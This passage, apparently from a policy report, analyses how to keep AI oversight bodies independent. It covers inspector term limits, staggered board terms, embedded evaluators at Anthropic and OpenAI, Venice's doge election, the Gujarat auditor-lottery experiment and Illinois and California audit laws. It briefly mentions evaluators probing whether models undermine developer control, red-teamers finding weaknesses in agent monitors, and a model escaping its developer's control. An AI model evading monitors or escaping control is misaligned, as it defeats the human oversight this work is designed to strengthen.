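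Term limits continually remove experienced staff. If staff leave evenly over time, a seven-year limit means that about one in seven leaves each year and that the average person has been there three and a half years. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector needs two years to become fully useful. At any time, about 29 percent of inspectors would still be learning under a seven-year limit, and half would be under a four-year limit.

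The OPCW's limit on inspectors' terms caused a problem in September 2013, when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons and the organisation needed experienced inspectors within days. Its executive council authorised it to rehire people whose terms had recently ended. An AI inspectorate with a similar limit should keep a reserve list of former inspectors whose clearances are up to date. People on the list would have to stay out of AI companies, which may mean paying them.

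For AI, moving inspectors to a new assignment, as the nuclear limit does, looks better than making them leave, as the chemical limit does. Few people can test frontier models, and forcing them out of the profession after a set number of years would probably send many of them to work for the AI companies. Moving them to a different company's models breaks up their relationship with the first company and keeps their skills in oversight.

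### How staggered terms slow down an appointer

Rotation is meant to weaken a company's influence over overseers. Staggered terms, which end at different times, are meant to weaken the influence of whoever appoints them. If a board has n seats with T-year terms spread evenly, n/T seats fall vacant each year, so an appointer who holds office for Y years fills about nY/T seats. Appointing a majority takes a little over T/2 years, whatever the size of the board.

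| Board of seven | 7-year terms | 14-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | One a year | One every two years |
| Seats filled in four years | 4 | 2 |
| Seats filled in eight years | 7 | 4 |
| Time until an appointer has filled a majority | 3 to 4 years | 6 to 8 years |

If members serve staggered seven-year terms, a US president appoints a majority of them by the end of one presidential term. If they serve staggered 14-year terms, only a president who wins twice appoints a majority, and has it for at most two years. Where all the terms end together, as on the EU's scientific panel, whoever is in office on that date can replace every member.

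The arithmetic assumes that members serve their full terms, and they often don't. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with 14-year terms, so a president should fill about two in four years. President Trump filled four in his first term because governors had left early. A prediction of how fast a board will change should therefore set T to the average time members actually serve. On an AI board that could be short, since companies can offer its members well-paid jobs.

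Staggered terms offer no protection if the president can remove members at will, because the president doesn't have to wait for vacancies and can dismiss four of seven members in the first week. The Senate can delay the replacements but can't reinstate the members who were dismissed. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a member appointed to a new AI commission for 14 years would probably serve the full term only if no president chose to remove them.

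Long terms also have a drawback unrelated to politics, which is that members' technical knowledge can become outdated. Someone who joined an AI board in December 2012 for 14 years would be retiring now. They would have started about two months after AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning, and everything now called frontier AI would have appeared during their term. Board members can rely on younger staff only if they know enough to tell when the staff are wrong. Staggering also delays a government that wants to replace a captured board by as much as it delays one that wants to capture it.

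### Renewable and single terms

Members who can serve six years have very different incentives depending on how that time is divided into terms. With a single six-year term, they need nothing more from the appointer once appointed. With three two-year terms, they need the appointer's approval twice to stay the full six years, so the appointer in effect controls q, the chance that they stay.

Evidence from courts suggests that needing approval for another term affects how people decide. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon reported in 2004 that trial judges in Pennsylvania, who need voters' approval to stay on, gave longer sentences for violent crimes as their next election approached. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights used to serve renewable six-year terms, which left them dependent on their own governments for renomination. To address this, the court moved to a single nine-year term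 in 2010.

A single term also has drawbacks. Nobody can reward a good member or get rid of an idle one, and members in their last year have to think about their next job, which may be with a company. A single term therefore replaces pressure from the appointer with pressure from future employers. It works best for people who are near the end of their careers or have a secure post to go back to, and few of the best AI evaluators fit that description because most are young.

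A reasonable compromise is to give single terms to the people who vote on findings or decide what to investigate, and renewable contracts to technical staff, because colleagues can judge their work. Someone with no stake in any particular finding should decide whether to renew those contracts.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff had started work as embedded evaluators. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

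Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and the regulator decides who they are and when they move on. US law also bars a senior examiner from taking a paid job with the bank for a year afterwards. Evaluators work at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. The two arrangements are more alike in their risk of capture, since people who share an office with those they check can easily come to see things as they do. Examiners at the New York Fed became deferential even though they had legal authority.

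According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, from August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work, which is good practice. The job offer also shows that the revolving door can affect even a team this small.

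METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to say so publicly, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic's redaction rights seem much narrower in the terms that Сизов quotes from the October announcement. Anthropic can't veto a report and can require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Either METR did this assessment under older terms, or the fixed categories are broad enough to cover most of the important evidence.

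The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Her reason may well be genuine, since rivals would want evidence about how to build models faster. But if outsiders can't check the evidence, they have to rely on the evaluator's independence, which makes the length and terms of its relationship with the company more important.

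OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors, and includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. The stays are short:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
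- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- METR plans two assessments, one of misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and one of its monitoring.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

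Apollo and Transluce have different rules on publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible things to screen for, but the company still has some say over who examines it.

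Critics have focused on access. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

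Neither company appears to have announced a limit on how long an evaluator may stay or how often they may return. For individuals this hardly matters yet, because six weeks is too short to build up a lasting exchange of favours. The bigger worry is that people will leave before they understand what they are looking at. Short visits can work if the task is narrow. In two exercises this year, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, testers spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and both times they found new weaknesses.

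The lasting relationship is between the organisations. METR's list of updates shows seven other pieces of work on Anthropic between October 2025 and early November 2026, and three on OpenAI. METR raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it does need them to keep granting it access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. In the formula, s is now access and the company sets q. METR could send new people every month without changing s or q, just as a new audit partner doesn't change who pays the audit firm.

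A company can also end an evaluator's independence by buying the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A cooling-off period for individual staff does not prevent such an offer.

If these pilots become permanent postings, it will be worth limiting how long each evaluator stays. Evidence from auditing suggests that a good evaluator need not be moved within the first few years, and that a handover period would matter more than the exact date of the move. The new evaluator should also get the predecessor's full file, including everything the company redacted from the published report, so that the new review does not start from a version the company edited.

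The more urgent change is to set the organisation's term of access before it reports anything. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. The pilot ends in mid-January, so Transluce may be writing up its findings, and arguing with OpenAI about redactions, while it negotiates for further access. OpenAI could remove the pressure this puts on Transluce by signing the second agreement before seeing a draft of the first report.

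## Combining methods, and assigning overseers to companies

Limits on how long evaluators stay do little if the company they check can choose its evaluators. Appointing overseers is a separate step from assigning them to companies, so a government can run an honest appointment process and still let a company pick the most agreeable person on the list. A government can also use different methods at different steps, so that one makes up for a weakness in another. Venice combined lots and votes to choose its head of state for more than five centuries, and an experiment in India tested assigning auditors to polluting factories by lot.

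### How Venice elected its doge

The doge of Venice held office for life, so the city's leading families had good reason to worry about who chose him. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the Great Council, an assembly of male aristocrats, elected each doge in ten rounds. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) analyses the procedure as if it were a computer security protocol.

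| Round | Method | Result | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council | |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of those 30 | |
| 3 | Vote | 40 electors | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of those 40 | |
| 5 | Vote | 25 electors | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of those 25 | |
| 7 | Vote | 45 electors | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of those 45 | |
| 9 | Vote | 41 electors | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

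No family could have two members in the same group, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him.

Choosing Venice's final electors by lot hid them from anyone who wanted to bribe them in advance. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, describes a less obvious benefit. When a direct vote has a fixed threshold, a few bribed voters can turn a near miss into a win, so their votes are worth a lot of money. With a draw, each extra supporter raises a candidate's chances only slightly. In a later version of the paper, Molinari (2020) adds that the Venetians also sequestered the voters.

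Voting between the draws let electors use their judgement. In every voting round except the last, a nominee needed the votes of about three-quarters of the group, so two or three small factions could not combine to outvote the largest. The high thresholds also gave minorities some bargaining power. Mowbray and Gollmann model an electorate of 480 people split into two factions. If the smaller faction had at least 138 members (29 percent), the election would more likely than not reach a point where neither side had enough votes on its own and the two had to negotiate.

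Some of the complexity probably had no effect on the result. The first two draws may have been there because 30 balls are easier to mix in an urn than 480. A seven-round version would produce almost the same odds. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the rest was "security theatre", a long ritual in which the aristocrats showed each other that they took the election seriously and would accept the winner.

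How well Venice's procedure resists bribery depends on how many voters the briber can buy. In a simple majority vote, buying 51 percent of the electorate guarantees victory, while buying 49 percent may achieve nothing. Under Venice's procedure, if the electorate is large and everyone who hasn't been bribed opposes the briber's candidate, Mowbray and Gollmann's formula gives that candidate about a 67 percent chance of winning when 60 percent of voters have been bought, and about 33 percent when 40 percent have. An AI oversight body that copied Venice would therefore be safer than one using a majority vote if a company had won over most of the experts, but less safe if it had won over a third of them.

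We can't tell from history how well the procedure worked. After 1268, only two of 75 doges came from the same family as their predecessor, compared with seven of the 43 before. But Mowbray and Gollmann attribute most of that change to an earlier reform, which stopped doges from naming a co-ruler who then succeeded them. The pool also stayed narrow, since 70 of the 75 came from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297. Genoa adopted an elaborate mix of votes, nominations and lots in 1528. According to Molinari, in *Much ado about nothing*, that system was heavily biased and could not bring peace among the nobles, so combining methods is not enough by itself to prevent capture.

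The easiest way to cheat in Venice was probably through the person who drew the lots. From 1328 this was a boy, the first one a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. A faction could have trained a boy to draw its members' lots and placed him where the official would see him first, though Mowbray and Gollmann don't report that anyone did. Drawing lots in public with lottery machines, as organisers did in Michigan, removes most of that risk.

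### Drawing lots among vetted experts

For AI, the simplest combination is to vet candidates first and then draw members by lottery from everyone who passes. Examiners test each candidate's skill and check for ties to companies, which a lottery can't do. Even imperfect checks help a lot, because a lottery protects a board only when most of its pool is honest. The lottery stops the examiners from picking their favourites. The examiners can still tilt the pool, but only by admitting or rejecting many people without knowing who will serve.

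Vetting should come before the draw, because examiners who vet people afterwards know whom they are rejecting and can keep finding faults until a friendly candidate is drawn. Some objections, such as a new job offer, will only emerge later, so the rules should list in advance the acceptable grounds for rejecting someone after the draw.

A lottery can also produce a board with seven cybersecurity specialists and nobody who understands biology. Organisers could fix this with quotas for each field, or by borrowing a step from Venice: nine people drawn by lot from the vetted pool would elect the board, with seven votes needed for each member. If 60 percent of the pool is compromised, compromised people would hold at least seven of the nine places, enough to control the election, about 23 percent of the time. If a simple majority were enough, they would control it about 73 percent of the time.

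The drawback is that the nine might deadlock. Honest members would hold seven places in only about 3 percent of draws, and in roughly three draws out of four the two sides would have to bargain. Venetian nobles had a reason to settle because they needed a doge, but an AI company might prefer that the board never form. The rules would therefore need a fallback, such as drawing the whole board by lot if the nine have not agreed within a month.

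Nobody appears to have tested a vetted lottery on a board that oversees a technology. The nearest evidence comes from auditors who were assigned to factories by lottery.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. No audit firm could check the same factory for more than three years in a row.

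*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards had not worked. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 factories subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system, chosen at random, and changed four things for the rest:

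1. Researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor. They invited every certified firm to take part, and more volunteered than they needed.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
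4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat visits. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported only 7 percent of those factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

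The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, though suspiciously many particle readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from better firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system than at those under the old one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The difference in average pollution depends partly on a few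 factories under the old system with very high readings, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 percent.

### Which parts of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the first three changes as a package, so their experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without central pay or repeat visits. They argue that the changes depend on each other, which is plausible, though the experiment did not test it. A factory could still bribe an assigned auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor whom the factory could replace would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

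Accuracy pay began a year later, so there is separate evidence on its effect. The pollution that auditors reported at factories in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations as soon as the bonus started, with no such jump elsewhere. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not choose at random who got the bonus. Tentative evidence also supports the repeat visits, since audit firms became more accurate at factories under the old system after a college had checked one of their readings there.

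In Gujarat, everyone measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so a gap between two readings usually meant that someone had been careless or dishonest. Two honest teams can reach different conclusions about a frontier AI model because they thought of different ways to attack it. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team would therefore encourage both teams to run only the standard tests. Paying for accuracy would suit fixed tests that a second team can rerun on the same version of a model, while a reward for finding serious flaws would suit open-ended testing better.

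Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories. A random draw among four qualified evaluators and five developers would keep producing the same pairs, and each evaluator would know it would soon be assigned to every company again. Random assignment would still stop a company from dismissing an evaluator over a bad report, but it would do less to stop the company from being generous to all four.

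The regulator's power to punish also mattered. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of these factories at least once. Honest reports might have changed very little if the regulator couldn't punish anyone.

### How Illinois and California will choose AI auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but lets them choose the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York imposes a similar duty. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

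The Act has some useful rules on independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the results. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. The auditor's report must name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

But a developer that dislikes an honest report can hire a different auditor the next year, and every auditor will know it. A ban on payment by results doesn't remove that pressure. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, but the Illinois audit rules are looser in one respect, because they don't limit how many years an auditor may serve the same company. They also don't provide for repeat checks by a second team. The developer can redact the report before state officials see it, which would make it harder for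 them to check the auditor's work themselves.

The comparison with Gujarat has limits. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own published safety framework, which leaves less room for invented numbers than measuring pollution does. There will also be far fewer audits, and the press and rival companies will read each one closely. AI companies backed the bill, which passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Their support doesn't show that the audits will be weak, though they might have opposed a law that let the state pick the auditor.

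California has instead started with the pool of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

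AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions also banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature's summary of the final law mentions only the period of the audit. An auditor can therefore hope for an offer as soon as the report is finished. Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that later hired them, so this narrower rule probably leaves much of the problem unsolved.

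The second law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that the same agency must take steps towards selecting and regulating these organizations by 2028, after consulting working groups. Lawmakers dropped an early provision that would have given developers some protection in court if one of the organizations had certified their model. The system is voluntary, and the organizations must be independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

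Newsom then ordered the agency to carry out both laws faster. He also named four advisers to consider further steps, including requiring frontier companies to accept outside verifiers in their offices (Newsroom America, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). The announcement leaves open who would choose or pay those verifiers.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois | California |
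|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets auditors | State | State | Nobody in advance | State |
| Who assigns them | Factory | Lot | Developer | No assignment by the state |
| Who pays them | Factory | Central fund | Developer | No central payment |
| Routine repeat checks | No | Yes, on 20% of readings | No | None announced |

Illinois requires developers to be audited, and California will have a register of vetted auditors. A state that combined the two would need only a few additions to copy the experiment. It could draw each developer's auditor from the register, charge the developer a standard fee, and spend part of the money on a second team that repeats some of the tests.

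A state would also have to decide which audits to leave to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications, finance and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises the auditors.

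Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this work. They think private firms could audit company governance and security, and suggest appointing them from a pool according to their expertise. They describe how existing regimes divide the work, but did not measure which regimes catch more problems. Unlike Gujarat's pool, theirs would let an official match auditors to companies by expertise, and that official could also choose auditors who are friendly to the company. Drawing at random from all the firms with the right expertise would keep most of the benefit of random assignment.

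### A 15-seat board with three kinds of member

A legislature could also combine methods within one board. Suppose the board has 15 seats and decides by simple majority, so eight compromised members can control it. If a lottery fills all 15 seats from an expert pool that is 60 percent compromised, the chance of a compromised majority is 79 percent by the binomial formula given earlier.

Now suppose the board has five experts from that pool, five citizens chosen by lot and five officials, each named by a different appointer. Assume the worst about the experts, that all five are compromised, and give each of the other ten a 10 percent chance of being compromised. The company then needs three of those ten, and the chance that it has them is

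1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) ≈ 7%

The 10 percent is a guess. The calculation also assumes that compromised members always vote together, that nobody changes sides after appointment, and that one member's being compromised makes no other member more likely to be. The result changes a good deal when these assumptions do:

| Board of 15 | Chance of a compromised majority |
|---|---|
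| 15 experts, each 60% likely to be compromised | 79% |
| Mixed board, each expert 60% likely, others 10% | 1% |
| Mixed board, all five experts compromised, others 10% | 7% |
| The same, but one appointer names all five officials, who are all compromised (10% chance) or all honest | 11% |
| All five experts compromised, citizens 30%, officials 10% | 32% |

Most of the improvement comes from bringing in people from less compromised pools, and the mixing itself adds no protection. On the same assumptions, a board of 15 citizens would have a compromised majority about once in 30,000 draws. The board needs experts for their knowledge, and giving them only five seats limits the risk they add.

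The last row of the table is the most worrying, because citizens will get much of their understanding of AI from the experts on the board, and a compromised expert could persuade honest citizens without bribing them. The board should therefore also hear from outside critics, and the citizens should have time to discuss the evidence without the experts.

As with other split appointments, separate appointers help only if they answer to different people. If five allies of one president each name an official, the result is much closer to the fourth row than the third.

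Requiring a two-thirds board vote to block a model would undo much of this protection. If all five experts were compromised, the company would need only one more member to prevent a block, and it would have a 65 percent chance of getting one.

### What a mixed board loses in skill and speed

A board of fifteen experts could include three people from each of five fields, such as cybersecurity and biology, while a board of five experts and ten other members can include only one from each. If the biologist has a conflict of interest and must stand aside, nobody left on the smaller panel of experts can judge whether a model helps people make a pathogen. The ten other members can also outvote the experts, even when the experts are honest and right.

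The board can reduce both problems by not voting on technical findings. A team of evaluators, assigned to the company by lot, would test the model and report to the board. A second team would repeat a sample of the tests, and the board would then decide how to respond. The board's own experts would mainly explain the findings and point out gaps. If one of these experts stood aside, the board could borrow a specialist from the vetted pool. This costs more than a single expert panel and works only if there are enough independent evaluators for two teams.

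The loss of speed is harder to avoid. Citizens need days or weeks of preparation before their first decision, and new members need the same when they join. Fifteen people with different backgrounds will also take longer to discuss a report than five specialists who have worked together for years. A few extra weeks hardly matter for a decision about next year's testing standards, but they could matter a great deal if a model has escaped its developer's control.

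For emergencies, the board could keep a duty panel of one expert, one citizen and one official, redrawn each month from members who have finished their training. Two votes would suspend a model until the full board met, perhaps a week later. Such a small panel is easier to capture. If the expert is compromised and each of the other two has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, the company controls the panel 19 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the full board. The full board should therefore also review the panel's refusals to suspend a model, because a captured panel would leave a dangerous model running.
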